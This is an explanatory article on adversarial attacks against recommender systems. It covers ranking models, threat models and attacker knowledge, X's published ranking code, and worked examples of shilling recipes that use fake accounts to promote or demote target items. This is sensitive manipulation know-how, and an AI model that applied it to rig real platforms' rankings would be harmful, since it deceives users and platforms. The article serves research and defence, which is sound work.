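# Adversarial attacks on recommender systems: threat models, attacker knowledge, and the limits of content-based manipulation

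## How recommender systems rank items and where outsiders can influence them

A recommender system is software that ranks a catalogue of items, such as products, films, songs, news articles or posts, separately for each user and displays the top of that ranking. It ranks items using data, much of which comes from outsiders. Customers click, buy and rate, while sellers and creators upload titles, descriptions and pictures. An adversarial attack on a recommender is a deliberate change to such data that moves an item up (promotion) or down (demotion) in other people's lists. Researchers call the recommender under attack the victim model and the item being promoted or demoted the target item.

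Whether a change has any effect depends on how the victim model ranks items. *The Like Trap* (2026), a paper on poisoning attacks, lists similarity-based, graph-based and sequential methods, as well as plain popularity rankings, among those used on social media platforms. Most of these learn only from user behaviour.

### Learning from other people's behaviour

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from other people's behaviour, and in its pure form it uses no information about the items themselves. It works from a table with one row per user and one column per item. In the invented example below, four users have rated films from 1 to 5, and Ana has not yet seen film D.

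| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Chloe | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Nearest-neighbour prediction estimates Ana's missing rating for film D in two steps. The system first measures how similar Ana's ratings are to each other user's on the films both have rated. A common measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from 1 (the two sets of ratings rise and fall together) to −1 (they move in opposite directions). Ana's correlation is 0.97 with both Ben and Dev, and −1 with Chloe. The system then averages the most similar users' ratings of film D, weighting each by similarity. Ben's 4 and Dev's 5 give a prediction of 4.5, so film D goes near the top of Ana's list.

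Suppose someone opens a fifth account, copies Ana's ratings of films A, B and C, and gives film D a 1. The new account's ratings correlate perfectly with Ana's. If the system averages over the three nearest neighbours, her predicted rating for film D drops from 4.5 to about 3.3, although nobody has changed the film or her account.

Star ratings are explicit feedback because the user states an opinion. Clicks, viewing times and purchases are implicit feedback, which a service logs automatically. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR* that most real-world feedback is implicit, and that implicit feedback contains only positive observations. An empty cell in the table may mean that the user dislikes the item or has never come across it.

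Larger systems usually compress the table. Matrix factorization gives every user and every item a short list of numbers (a vector, also called an embedding) and computes the score of an item for a user by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results:

score(user, item) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ

Here w is the user's vector, h is the item's vector and k is the number of entries in each. For a user with the vector (2, 0.5), an item at (1.5, 1) scores 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and an item at (0.2, 2) scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the first item ranks higher. Training starts with arbitrary values for the vectors and adjusts them until the scores fit the recorded behaviour.

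Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), a fitting method from Rendle and colleagues that is still a common baseline, shows how a fake click can affect rankings. BPR converts the click log into triples (user, item i, item j), where the user has interacted with i but not with j, and assumes that the user prefers i. For each triple it draws, the algorithm adjusts the vectors so that the score of i rises relative to the score of j. A single click on a target item therefore counts, in principle, as a preference for that item over every item the account has not clicked. Because each item has only one vector, which is used to compute its score for all users, an adjustment caused by a fake account also changes the item's score for real people. BPR also puts new items at a disadvantage, because an item that nobody has clicked can only appear as j, the item to be ranked below i.

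Graph models represent the same data as a network, with a line between a user and each item that the user has interacted with. *LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a deliberately simple version. Every user and item begins with a trainable vector. In each round, a user's new vector is a weighted sum of the vectors of the items connected to that user, and an item's new vector is a weighted sum of its users' vectors. The weight of a line is 1/√(number of the user's lines × number of the item's lines). For a user with four interactions, the line to an item with nine interactions has weight 1/6, while the line to an item with 900 has weight 1/60. After a few rounds, the model averages the vectors from all rounds and scores items with the same multiplication as in matrix factorization. The second round already links users who share items, so an interaction added by one account also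 affects other users' vectors.

LightGCN identifies each item only by an ID number and has no information about the item itself. To build it, He and colleagues simplified an earlier graph model, NGCF, which passed the vectors through additional neural-network operations. Removing those operations raised recall (the share of relevant items that the model retrieves) on the Gowalla dataset from 0.155 to 0.174. They argued that an ID carries no meaning for such operations to extract.

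Sequential models also use the order of a user's actions. The best-known example is SASRec, which Kang and McAuley (2018) introduced in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*. It takes a user's most recent actions (up to 200 in their film dataset and up to 50 in the others), marks each with its position, and uses self-attention to weight the past items when predicting the next one. This produces a vector that summarizes the history, which the model multiplies with each item's vector to score the items. How much order matters seems to depend on the data. When Kang and McAuley removed the position markers, the ranking got worse on three datasets and slightly better on the sparsest, where users had fewer than eight actions on average. SASRec stores no vector for each user, so any action that enters someone's history can alter that person's next list without retraining.

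### Ranking by what an item contains

A content-based recommender ranks items using their own content, such as pictures or descriptions. An encoder, usually a neural network trained on a large general collection of images or text, converts this content into a vector, and items that look or read alike get similar vectors. The simplest systems average the vectors of the items a user has liked and rank other items by their similarity to that average.

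This matters most for cold items, which have no recorded interactions, unlike warm items, which have some. A purely collaborative model has learned nothing useful about a cold item, but an encoder can produce a vector for it as soon as the seller uploads a photograph. Many services therefore combine both approaches. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) surveys solutions to the cold-item problem, starting with content features and moving through graph relations and data from other domains to the general knowledge in language models.

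VBPR (Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking) is a hybrid recommender that attack researchers can analyse term by term. It extends matrix factorization with two terms that depend on the product image (He and McAuley, 2015). An image network first produces 4,096 numbers per picture, and a learned matrix reduces them to a short vector (ten numbers in the main comparison). The first term multiplies this vector by a vector for the user's visual taste. The second is a visual bias, which measures how much users in general like pictures of that kind. Because this bias is the same for everybody, a picture that scores well on it raises the item's score for every user.

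He and McAuley measured the benefit as the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the model ranks an item the user chose above one the user did not. Chance is 0.5. They defined cold items more loosely, as those with fewer than five interactions in the training data. On such items in Amazon's women's clothing category, ordinary matrix factorization scored 0.528 and VBPR scored 0.681. On Tradesy.com, a second-hand clothing site where about 80% of the test items were cold, the scores were 0.524 and 0.759. The gain was smaller for mobile phones and their accessories, from 0.535 to 0.606, and a method that used only images scored higher there, at 0.632. Appearance seems to be a strong signal for clothes and a weaker one for phones. These cold-item results don't show how much weight a hybrid gives to content once interactions accumulate.

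In some recommenders built on large language models, the language model generates the recommendations from a prompt containing the user's history and the candidate items, written as text or special codes. In others, the language model only assists a conventional recommender, for example by encoding item descriptions (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*).

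### Measuring a ranking

Nearly all of the attack literature uses two metrics. The hit rate, HR@K, is the share of users whose top K recommendations contain the item of interest. Normalized discounted cumulative gain, NDCG@K, also accounts for the item's position. An item of interest at position p contributes 1/log₂(p + 1) if p ≤ K and 0 otherwise. The user's total is then divided by the highest possible total, which is 1 when each user has only one such item, so in that case the division has no effect.

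Consider a catalogue of three items, A, B and C, with three users and K = 2. The item of interest is C.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Contribution to HR@2 | Contribution to NDCG@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | C | A | B | 1 | 1/log₂2 = 1 |
| User 2 | A | C | B | 1 | 1/log₂3 = 0.63 |
| User 3 | A | B | C | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.67 | 0.54 |

If C moved from second to first place for User 2, HR@2 would stay at 0.67 and NDCG@2 would rise to 0.67. In accuracy tests, the item of interest is one that the user chose and the researchers held back from training. In attack tests, it is the target item, and researchers measure the change in HR@K between the clean system and the attacked one.

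These numbers are less comparable across papers than they look. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, fed identical predictions into ten software libraries. Six of the seven that reported a hit rate at 20 returned 0.475, one of them after a small repair. The seventh returned 1.15, which is impossible for a share of users, because it counted the average number of hits. NDCG@20 ranged from 0.08 to 0.463, and the highest value resulted from a missing normalization. Seven of the 15 papers that Tamm and colleagues examined did not make clear which version of a metric they had used.

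The number of competing items makes an even bigger difference. To save computation, Kang and McAuley ranked each test item against only 100 randomly drawn alternatives. A random ordering of 101 items puts the test item in the top ten about 10% of the time. Over the full catalogue of 57,289 beauty products in their Amazon data, it would do so about 0.02% of the time. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (2020) reports much lower absolute values with full rankings than earlier work did with samples. Sampling can also distort comparisons between models, a problem that *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) credits Krichene and Rendle with exposing. A 30% hit rate for a target item is therefore much harder to achieve against the full catalogue than against 100 sampled items.

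### Three points of entry

An outsider can alter three kinds of input, and each recommender is exposed only to changes in the inputs that it uses.

| Input | How an outsider changes it | Recommenders that read it |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Opens or controls accounts that click, rate or buy | Nearest-neighbour, matrix factorization, graph and sequential models; hybrids; language-model recommenders that take a user's history as input |
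| Item content | Edits the text, images or metadata of an item | Content-based models, hybrids, recommenders built on language models |
| Model updates | Controls devices that take part in training | Federated recommenders |

Interactions are the most widely available way to influence a recommender, since even a content-based system needs some record of what its users liked. To use them, the attacker needs accounts whose behaviour the operator does not recognize as fake. How well the attacker can choose that behaviour depends partly on what they know about the victim model.

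Content is easier to change, because sellers are allowed to edit their listings, but fewer systems respond to it. A new title or photograph has no direct effect on an item's score in LightGCN or SASRec, though it can have an indirect effect if it persuades real people to click and those clicks enter the training data. In systems that process text, changing the text can affect the score directly. Wang, Cui and colleagues consider these systems, particularly those that contain language models, especially vulnerable to small malicious edits in item descriptions.

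In federated training, users' devices keep their data and send only model updates (gradients) to a central server, which combines them into a shared recommender. An attacker who controls some of those devices can upload manipulated gradients directly. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) call this model poisoning to distinguish it from data poisoning.

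## What the attacker wants, can do and is assumed to know

A threat model is the set of assumptions researchers make about the attacker when testing an attack: the attacker's goal, when they act, what resources they have, whether they need to stay unnoticed, and what they know about the victim model. Two attacks built on the same idea can produce very different results simply because one research team gave its attacker more accounts or a fuller copy of the training data.

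### Goals

A targeted attack promotes or demotes particular items, while an untargeted attack makes a service's recommendations worse overall. Wang, Yu and colleagues attribute targeted attacks mostly to individual vendors and untargeted ones to the platform's competitors. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also describes hybrid attacks that pursue both goals.

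A targeted attack can aim at all users or at one group, and this choice changes what counts as success. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, design their attack, SharpAP, for either goal. For the all-user goal they draw five target items at random and count a hit when at least one of the five appears in a user's top K, which is easier than getting one particular item there. For the group goal they split the users by a two-valued attribute, such as gender, and compute

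D@K = HR@K in the attacked group − HR@K in the other group

If the target items reach 8% of women and 3% of men, D@K is 0.05. If they reach 30% of both, D@K is 0, although far more people see them.

Some users are also harder to reach than others. UBA, an earlier attack that Xie and colleagues describe, estimates this difficulty and divides the fake accounts accordingly.

*Beyond Covers and Titles* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets a different goal for REAP, an attack in which a creator edits the cover and title of a newly uploaded video. The creator wants the video to rank higher for viewers whose interests are unrelated to it. The paper measures success by the average change in the video's rank, as a percentage of the catalogue. In a catalogue of 100,000 videos, a gain of 20 points could mean a move from position 60,000 to position 40,000, which no viewer would notice, so this measure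 should be reported with a hit rate.

### Timing and stealth

Data poisoning usually takes effect only after the operator retrains the victim model on data that includes the fake profiles. The attacker therefore has to choose those profiles by predicting the outcome of a training run that someone else will carry out. Wang, Gao and colleagues write this as one optimization problem inside another. In simplified notation:

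choose F to maximize A(θ), where θ minimizes L(D + F)

D is the real data, F is the fake data and θ are the model's parameters. L is the recommender's ordinary training error, and A measures the attacker's success, for example as the HR@K of the target item. An exact solution requires both D and the training procedure behind L, so an attacker who lacks either must use a substitute.

Content manipulation can work at ranking time instead, since an encoder can process new text or images without retraining. An attacker who can observe the result can then try again without waiting for the next training run. If the operator later trains on the edited listing, the edit also becomes poisoned training data. Attackers can act even earlier: SSLAttack, which Wang, Gao and colleagues include in their survey, injects data during a model's general pre-training, and the effect carries over to recommenders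 later built on that model.

Most attackers also need to avoid detection. Wang, Yu and colleagues point out that attackers must understand the detection algorithms and the patterns they flag to blend fake data into real data. Experiments often replace this requirement with a much simpler limit. In the main SharpAP experiments, a fake account may interact with no more items than the average real user. A profile of normal length can still look abnormal, for instance in its timing or its combination of items.

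Unlike REAP, which needs no fake accounts, *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses fake profiles to promote the target item by pairing it with another item that is easier to promote. The paper states that using fewer accounts doesn't guarantee stealth, because a detector might notice the repeated pairing. It therefore also tests a version in which only some of the fake profiles contain both items.

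### What a one per cent budget means

Researchers usually express the attacker's budget of fake accounts as a percentage of the number of real users. Xie and colleagues set it at 1% and let each fake account interact with as many items as the average real user. Their version of MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings, has 6,014 users who average 38 items each. The attacker therefore gets about 60 accounts and 2,280 interactions, which one patient person could probably produce by hand.

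Reaching the same percentage takes far more work on a large service. The table applies the percentage to the three datasets that Xie and colleagues use and to a hypothetical service with 100 million users. It also includes 0.05%, the lowest budget that Mao and colleagues test.

| | Users | Interactions per account | Accounts at 1% | Interactions at 1% | Accounts at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
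| MovieLens-1M (films) | 6,014 | 38 | 60 | 2,280 | 3 |
| Gowalla (places) | 13,149 | 33 | 131 | 4,323 | 7 |
| Amazon-book | 52,643 | 57 | 526 | 29,982 | 26 |
| Invented service | 100,000,000 | 38 | 1,000,000 | 38,000,000 | 50,000 |

Mao and colleagues consider a budget of 1% unrealistic for large platforms. Many sites limit how many accounts one device or internet address can register, and buying and running accounts takes money and labour. In their example of a platform with a million users, lowering the budget from 1% to 0.05% cuts the number of accounts needed from 10,000 to 500. On the invented service, the attacker would still have to register and operate 50,000 accounts and hide them from the platform's bot detection. Mao and colleagues say they measure the effect of the poisoned data and don't test an attack against all of those controls.

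Experiments on MovieLens-1M couldn't have tested much smaller attack budgets. The dataset has about 6,000 users, so 0.05% is three accounts and 0.01% is less than one. Sixty accounts on a service with 100 million users would be 0.00006% of users, a share too small to reproduce in a dataset of this size.

Stating the attack budget as a percentage of users also obscures how heavily the attack promotes the target item. The average item has about 70 interactions in the MovieLens data, 31 in Gowalla and 33 in Amazon-book. If every fake account clicks the target item, a 1% budget adds 60 interactions on MovieLens, 131 on Gowalla and 526 on Amazon-book. For an average item, that nearly doubles the interactions on MovieLens and adds about 16 times the existing number on Amazon-book. The effect of a 1% budget on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

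How the data is prepared also changes the attacker's budget. Xie and colleagues keep only the five-star ratings in MovieLens-1M. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a software library for comparing attacks and defences, keeps 567,533 interactions from 5,950 users, or about 95 each. Applied to that data, the same rule would give the attacker about 5,700 interactions instead of 2,280, with almost the same number of accounts.

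### Five questions about knowledge

Researchers usually summarize the attacker's knowledge with a single label. A white-box attacker knows the model, its parameters and its training data. A grey-box attacker knows all or much of the training data but not the model. A black-box attacker knows neither and works from public information or from the system's outputs.

Researchers use the terms grey-box and black-box differently. Xie and colleagues call SharpAP grey-box because the attacker has all the real interactions but doesn't know the model. Mao and colleagues call IndirectAD black-box, although their attacker has part of the training data. Wang, Ye and colleagues call that situation grey-box. They reserve black-box for attackers whose only feedback comes from spy users, accounts the attacker opens to see what the victim model recommends. Wang, Cao and colleagues call REAP black-box, but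 its attacker may query the system's scores for other people.

It is more informative to ask five separate questions:

- Does the attacker know the algorithm, meaning the type of model and how the operator trains it?
- Does the attacker know the parameters that the model has learned?
- How much of the training data does the attacker have?
- Which outputs can the attacker see, for which users and how often?
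- What does the attacker know about the defences, such as filters for fake accounts?

An attacker who has the full data and knows the algorithm can estimate the victim model's parameters by training a copy. In federated systems, each participating device normally receives the shared part of the model, so an attacker who controls one device gets those parameters without having other people's data.

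The table lists what each attack uses to construct its fake profiles or edits. "No" means that the attack works without that knowledge.

| Attack | Algorithm | Parameters | Training data | Outputs | Defences | Label and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attacks in general | Yes | Yes | All | Attacker can compute them | Not part of the definition | White-box, Wang, Ye and colleagues |
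| Random attack (target plus random items) | No | No | A list of items | No | No | "Low-knowledge", Wang, Ye and colleagues |
| Popular attack (target plus some popular and many random items) | No | No | Which items are most popular | No | No | Heuristic, Xie and colleagues |
| SharpAP | No, uses a surrogate model | No | All real interactions | No | No | Grey-box, Xie and colleagues |
| IndirectAD | No, uses a surrogate model | No | Part, from the same platform or a closely related domain | No | No | Black-box, Mao and colleagues |
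| Spy-user attacks | No | No | No | Recommendations shown to the attacker's own accounts | No | Black-box, Wang, Ye and colleagues |
| REAP with queries | No | No | Popular titles and covers among the intended viewers | Ranks for 500 users, 200 queries | Range of re-encoding settings | Black-box, Wang, Cao and colleagues |
| REAP without queries | No, uses a surrogate model | No | Popular titles and covers, plus data for the surrogate | No | Range of re-encoding settings | Variant in Wang, Cao and colleagues |

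In the two REAP rows, the attacker is assumed to have a good idea of how the platform will process an uploaded video. Video platforms compress and rescale every upload, and sometimes crop it, which can destroy an edit that depends on exact pixel values. REAP tests each candidate edit on four simulated versions of this processing and prefers edits that survive. The assumption arises because these simulations draw on the same range of settings as the final test.

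Hardly any of the attacks in the table require knowledge of defences against fake accounts. This makes them less demanding, but an attacker who uses them has no particular reason to expect the fake profiles to get past a filter.

### Getting hold of data and outputs

Xie and colleagues argue that attackers can collect user behaviour through open APIs (interfaces through which programs read a service's data) or by scraping public profiles. This is plausible for ratings and reviews that a site displays next to a user name, but much less plausible for implicit feedback, which a service does not normally publish.

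Xie and colleagues blur this difference in their experiments by treating five-star film ratings as implicit feedback and giving the attacker all the real interactions. Someone who scraped ratings from a service that ranks by clicks would have a different and probably much smaller dataset. Full access to the data looks like the hardest of SharpAP's assumptions to satisfy.

Mao and colleagues assume the attacker knows less. They point to the product reviews that Amazon has released for research, public data from the games platform Steam, and the anonymized film ratings that Netflix released for its Netflix Prize competition. An attacker can train a surrogate model on these datasets, but they are snapshots and omit items added later. Mao and colleagues treat data from an unrelated platform as a harder case, because users there may behave differently.

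Anyone can get a small number of outputs by opening an account, clicking on a few items and looking at the resulting recommendations. But the account holder sees only the top of one list. If the target item moves from position 50,000 to position 5,000, the attacker sees no change and can't tell a promising attempt from a useless one.

REAP's queries give the attacker much more information than this. Each of the 200 queries returns the average change in the video's rank over 500 users and four simulated re-encodings, so the search for one edit draws on 400,000 rank comparisons, many of them at positions that no feed would display. Wang, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that real creators rarely have such access and say that they allow it to favour the attacker. This is sensible for a paper that proposes a defence, because a defence that holds against an unusually well-informed attacker should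 also hold against a weaker one. It is less suitable for estimating what an ordinary creator could achieve. The variant that selects its edit on a surrogate model is closer to an ordinary creator's situation.

### Published ranking code

Researchers commonly justify assuming that the attacker doesn't know the algorithm by noting that platforms rarely disclose it. X, formerly Twitter, is the main exception. *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, early 2026) described it as the only major social network to have made elements of its recommendation algorithm open source.

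Twitter first released ranking code at the end of March 2023. An article in the personal newsletter helloai, *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, describes that system as a sprawl of separate services with hundreds of hand-built features. It also gives weights of roughly −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the tweet's author engages with, but it attributes them to a leaked file, so they are weak evidence of how the live system worked.

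Soon afterwards, the US government's National Vulnerability Database listed *CVE-2023-29218*, which concerns groups of accounts that unfollow, mute, block and report the same account. According to the record, this lowers the targeted account's reputation score in Twitter's code, and people exploited the weakness in March and April 2023. In threat-model terms, the goal is to demote an author rather than a single post, and the budget consists of accounts that may well belong to real people.

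In June 2023 the record's status changed to "disputed". The company says the effect of such negative signals on ranking is a conscious design decision, not a vulnerability. It has a point, since blocks and reports are useful evidence of spam. But the design also lets anyone who can organize enough accounts influence ranking.

The record is only weak evidence that publishing the code helped attackers. Any exploitation earlier in March came before the release, and people can guess without reading the source code that mass reporting hurts an account.

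X published a new system in January 2026. It ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, which PPC Land (2026) reports X adapted from the Grok-1 language model. Researchers told Engadget that the published code didn't provide the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works. In May the company added a small pre-trained version of its ranking model, Phoenix. In the documentation for that release, X (2026) gives the formula for a post's score:

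score = Σ weight × P(action)

For each viewer, the model predicts the probability of 15 actions, including likes, replies, blocks and reports. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights.

An attacker who knows the weights can work out which predicted reactions affect a post's score most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has weight 1 and a report has weight −50. A post with a 10% predicted chance of a like and no predicted chance of a report scores 0.10. If the predicted chance of a report rises to 0.1%, the score falls to 0.05, the same drop as halving the predicted chance of a like. Fake reports lower the score only if they change the model's predictions.

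Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports, citing TechCrunch, that X's August release included the actual weights for the different signals and was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. X gave outside researchers early access, and according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), they trained and ran the Phoenix scorer independently.

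Running the published code doesn't prove that the live service uses the same code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised in July that, after a security review, X would open its entire codebase and invite third parties to verify that the live service matches it.

An attacker who studies these releases has almost the reverse of grey-box knowledge. They know the algorithm and the scoring weights in detail, but neither Business Standard nor ETV Bharat mentions a release of users' interaction histories. They could build a surrogate model with the right structure but would need other data to train it. SharpAP and IndirectAD assume an attacker who has real interactions and guesses at the model, so their results don't directly show how much published code helps an attacker.

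X has been more careful about disclosing its defences. The May release included a component for tasks such as spam detection, but in August the company withheld the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that bad actors couldn't use them to evade those rules or create spam. At the same time, it began testing a page that shows users the labels that may limit the reach of their account or posts. Business Standard reports that X is initially offering the page to randomly selected accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the past month. Those users can see some of the moderation systems' decisions even where the code stays private.

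## Fake accounts that follow a fixed recipe

The fake account in the opening film example copied Ana's ratings, but few attackers can see a real user's ratings. For this reason, *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) considers attacks that copy real users' profiles the least practical kind. Most other early shilling attacks follow a recipe, a short rule for what each fake account should rate and how, based on information that is public or easy to guess.

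### The parts of a fake profile

A fake profile contains three kinds of items. The target item gets the highest possible rating in a promotion attack and the lowest in a demotion attack. The attacker chooses the selected items deliberately, for example by picking best-sellers. Filler items, usually chosen at random, make the account look like an ordinary user's. According to *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020), every fake profile has the same selected items but different fillers. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) adds that varying the fillers makes the accounts harder to detect.

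Selected and filler items also give the account its influence, because a nearest-neighbour recommender uses them to measure how similar the account is to a real user.

### How fake neighbours change a prediction

The film example averaged the neighbours' ratings directly. Many systems correct for the fact that some people rate more generously than others. They start from the user's own mean rating and add the neighbours' average deviation from their own means, weighted by similarity:

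prediction = user's mean + Σ [similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's mean)] / Σ similarity

Suppose a user has a mean rating of 3 and two real neighbours who both disliked the target item. An attacker then adds three fake accounts, each with a mean rating of 3.5 and a rating of 5 for the target item.

| Neighbour | Similarity | Rating of target minus own mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
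| Real neighbour 1 | 0.8 | −1.5 | −1.20 |
| Real neighbour 2 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.60 |
| Each of three fake accounts | 0.7 | +1.5 | +1.05 |

Without the fake accounts, the prediction is 3 + (−1.80 / 1.4) = 1.71. With them, it is 3 + (−1.80 + 3.15) / (1.4 + 2.1) = 3.39. The fake accounts have moved the target item's predicted rating from well below the user's average to somewhat above it.

This works only if the fake accounts share enough items with the user. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, attacked a system that reduces the similarity between accounts with few rated films in common. If two accounts share n rated films, and n is below 50, the system multiplies their similarity by n/50. If each fake account in the example shared ten films with the user, its similarity would fall from 0.7 to 0.14 and the prediction would only reach 2.36. With seven shared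 films, the similarity would be 0.098, and the system would ignore the account because it discards similarities below 0.1.

### Five recipes

The table gives the promotion version of the first four attacks. Love/hate appears in its demotion version.

| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random items, with ratings scattered around the system's overall mean | The overall mean and spread of ratings |
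| Average | None | Random items, each rated near its own mean | The mean rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Very popular items, rated highest | Random items, usually rated as in the random attack | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Items that one group of users likes, rated highest | Other items, rated lowest in the most effective version | What that group likes |
| Love/hate | None | Random items, rated highest, while the target gets the lowest rating | A list of items |

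The random attack takes little effort but is fairly weak, because random ratings agree with a real user's only by chance. The average attack does better because people's ratings of a film tend to lie around its mean, so an account that gives every film roughly its mean rating agrees a little with almost everyone. The attacker needs to know these means, but they can be easy to find. Lam and Riedl point out that MovieLens, the film recommender run by their research group, displayed average ratings, as did the Internet Movie Database.

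The bandwagon attack exploits the fact that a few items get most of the attention. A fake account that rates the current best-sellers has items in common with a large share of users, so it is very likely to become their nearest neighbour, as *Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) explains. Mobasher and colleagues found the attack about as effective as the average attack against user-based filtering, although it requires only public information, such as which books are selling well, and no data from the system itself.

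A segment attack targets a specific group of users. In Mobasher and colleagues' example, a writer promoting a new children's fantasy book would rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books, so the fake accounts give high ratings to both the Harry Potter series and the new book.

The love/hate attack, which *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) lists among the standard recipes, relies on rating the target far below the account's mean rating. An account that gives 39 films a 5 and the target a 1 has a mean of 4.9, so its rating of the target is 3.9 below its mean. With a more ordinary mean of 3.6, the same rating would be only 2.6 below. But identical ratings for the other films contain no information about taste. If the system computes the correlation between two users only from the films both have rated, and the account gave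 all of those a 5, the correlation is undefined. The attack's success therefore depends on implementation details that an outsider can't see.

### The 2004 experiment

Lam and Riedl tested the random and average attacks on 999,799 MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts and promoted or demoted 22 target films, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each. They ran every attack against two recommenders. The user-based one predicts a user's rating from the ratings of similar users, as in the example above. The item-based one finds films with rating patterns similar to the target's and averages the user's own ratings of those films.

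Lam and Riedl measured the change in predicted ratings and counted how many target films appeared in the average user's top 40. They chose 40 because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. The table shows the results for 100 fake accounts, with the counts calculated from the percentage changes they report.

| Recommender and attack | Rise in predicted rating (promotion) | Target films in top 40 before | After promotion | After demotion |
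|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based, random | 0.83 | 0.57 | 10.0 | 0.39 |
| User-based, average | 1.30 | 0.57 | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Item-based, random | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| Item-based, average | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

Against the user-based recommender, the average attack filled more than a quarter of the top 40 with target films. Even 25 accounts got about eight target films in. The item-based recommender changed far less, and random accounts that gave the target films the lowest rating made them appear more often, the opposite of the intended effect. Lam and Riedl couldn't explain this.

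They also tested a colleague's suggestion that user-based filtering was easy to attack only because their version consulted just 20 neighbours. With 500 neighbours, the results hardly changed, though the system was slightly easier to manipulate overall.

Unpopular films were the easiest to promote on the user-based system. In the strongest attack, a film's number of ratings accounted for about 87% of the variation in how much it gained. The likely reason is that the prediction formula counts only neighbours who have rated the film, so a film with seven real ratings leaves at least 13 of the 20 places free for fake accounts. New releases have few ratings, and their producers have the most to gain. A long-standing MovieLens user had told the researchers that people were frequently shilling new films there, but the researchers looked hard for evidence of this and found none.

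These results come from attacks that used a very large number of fake ratings. The 100 fake accounts equalled only 1.3% of the number of real users, but each one rated every film in the catalogue, while the average real user had rated 134. They added 340,400 ratings in total, about a third as many as all the real users had given. Lam and Riedl designed the accounts this way to get around the discount for small overlaps, and they acknowledge that an operator could easily spot them. Mobasher and colleagues report from earlier experiments that an average attack on user-based filtering can work just as well when the fake accounts rate only a small subset of items. This may be partly because the similarity formula they give has no discount for small overlaps.

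### Item-based filtering and the segment attack

Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based filtering, partly because it resists shilling. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) explains that item-based filtering is more resistant because an attacker can write a whole user profile but can add only a few entries to an item's ratings, most of which come from real people. An item-based prediction averages the user's own past ratings, so fake accounts can't add a high rating to it directly. They can only change which of those ratings the system counts.

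The similarity measure makes even this hard for a random profile. For every account that has rated both films, the system multiplies the two ratings' differences from the account's mean. The sum of these products largely determines how similar the films are. In a random profile, the target film's rating is well above the mean and the fillers' ratings fall on both sides of it, so the products roughly cancel out. In an average profile, the products make the target look similar to well-rated films, which users have mostly rated highly. This probably explains the rise of 0.47 in the table.

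The segment attack is designed to exploit the same arithmetic. Suppose a fake account gives a 5 to the target and to three horror films, and a 1 to six other films. Its mean rating is 2.6. The target and each horror film are 2.4 above the mean, so the account contributes 2.4 × 2.4 = 5.76 to the similarity between them. The other films are 1.6 below the mean, so it contributes 2.4 × −1.6 = −3.84 to the similarity between the target and each of them. Every additional account of this kind makes the target more similar to the horror films and less similar to the rest. The system then predicts a horror fan's rating of the target from that person's high ratings of horror films.

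Mobasher and colleagues tested this on a smaller MovieLens dataset with 943 users. They defined the segment as people who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. With fake accounts equal to 1% of users, or about nine, the target's hit rate was far higher within the segment than among users in general. The segment attack also changed predictions for the segment more than the average attack did, although the average attack requires more knowledge. The segment attack still had a strong effect when the segment included anyone who liked two of the films. A second segment, built around Harrison Ford's films, gave similar results.

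The claim that item-based filtering resists shilling therefore held for the random, average and bandwagon attacks. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007) concluded from a larger set of simulations that both user-based and item-based algorithms are highly vulnerable to specific attacks, and that hybrid recommenders may be more robust.

### Why the recipes have less effect on click data

More recent experiments mostly use these recipes as baselines for more elaborate attacks, and the recipes often have very little effect in those tests. Xie and colleagues ran a random attack and a popular attack on MovieLens-1M with fake accounts equal to 1% of users. The popular attack, which resembles a bandwagon attack, draws 10% of each profile from the most popular items and chooses the rest at random.

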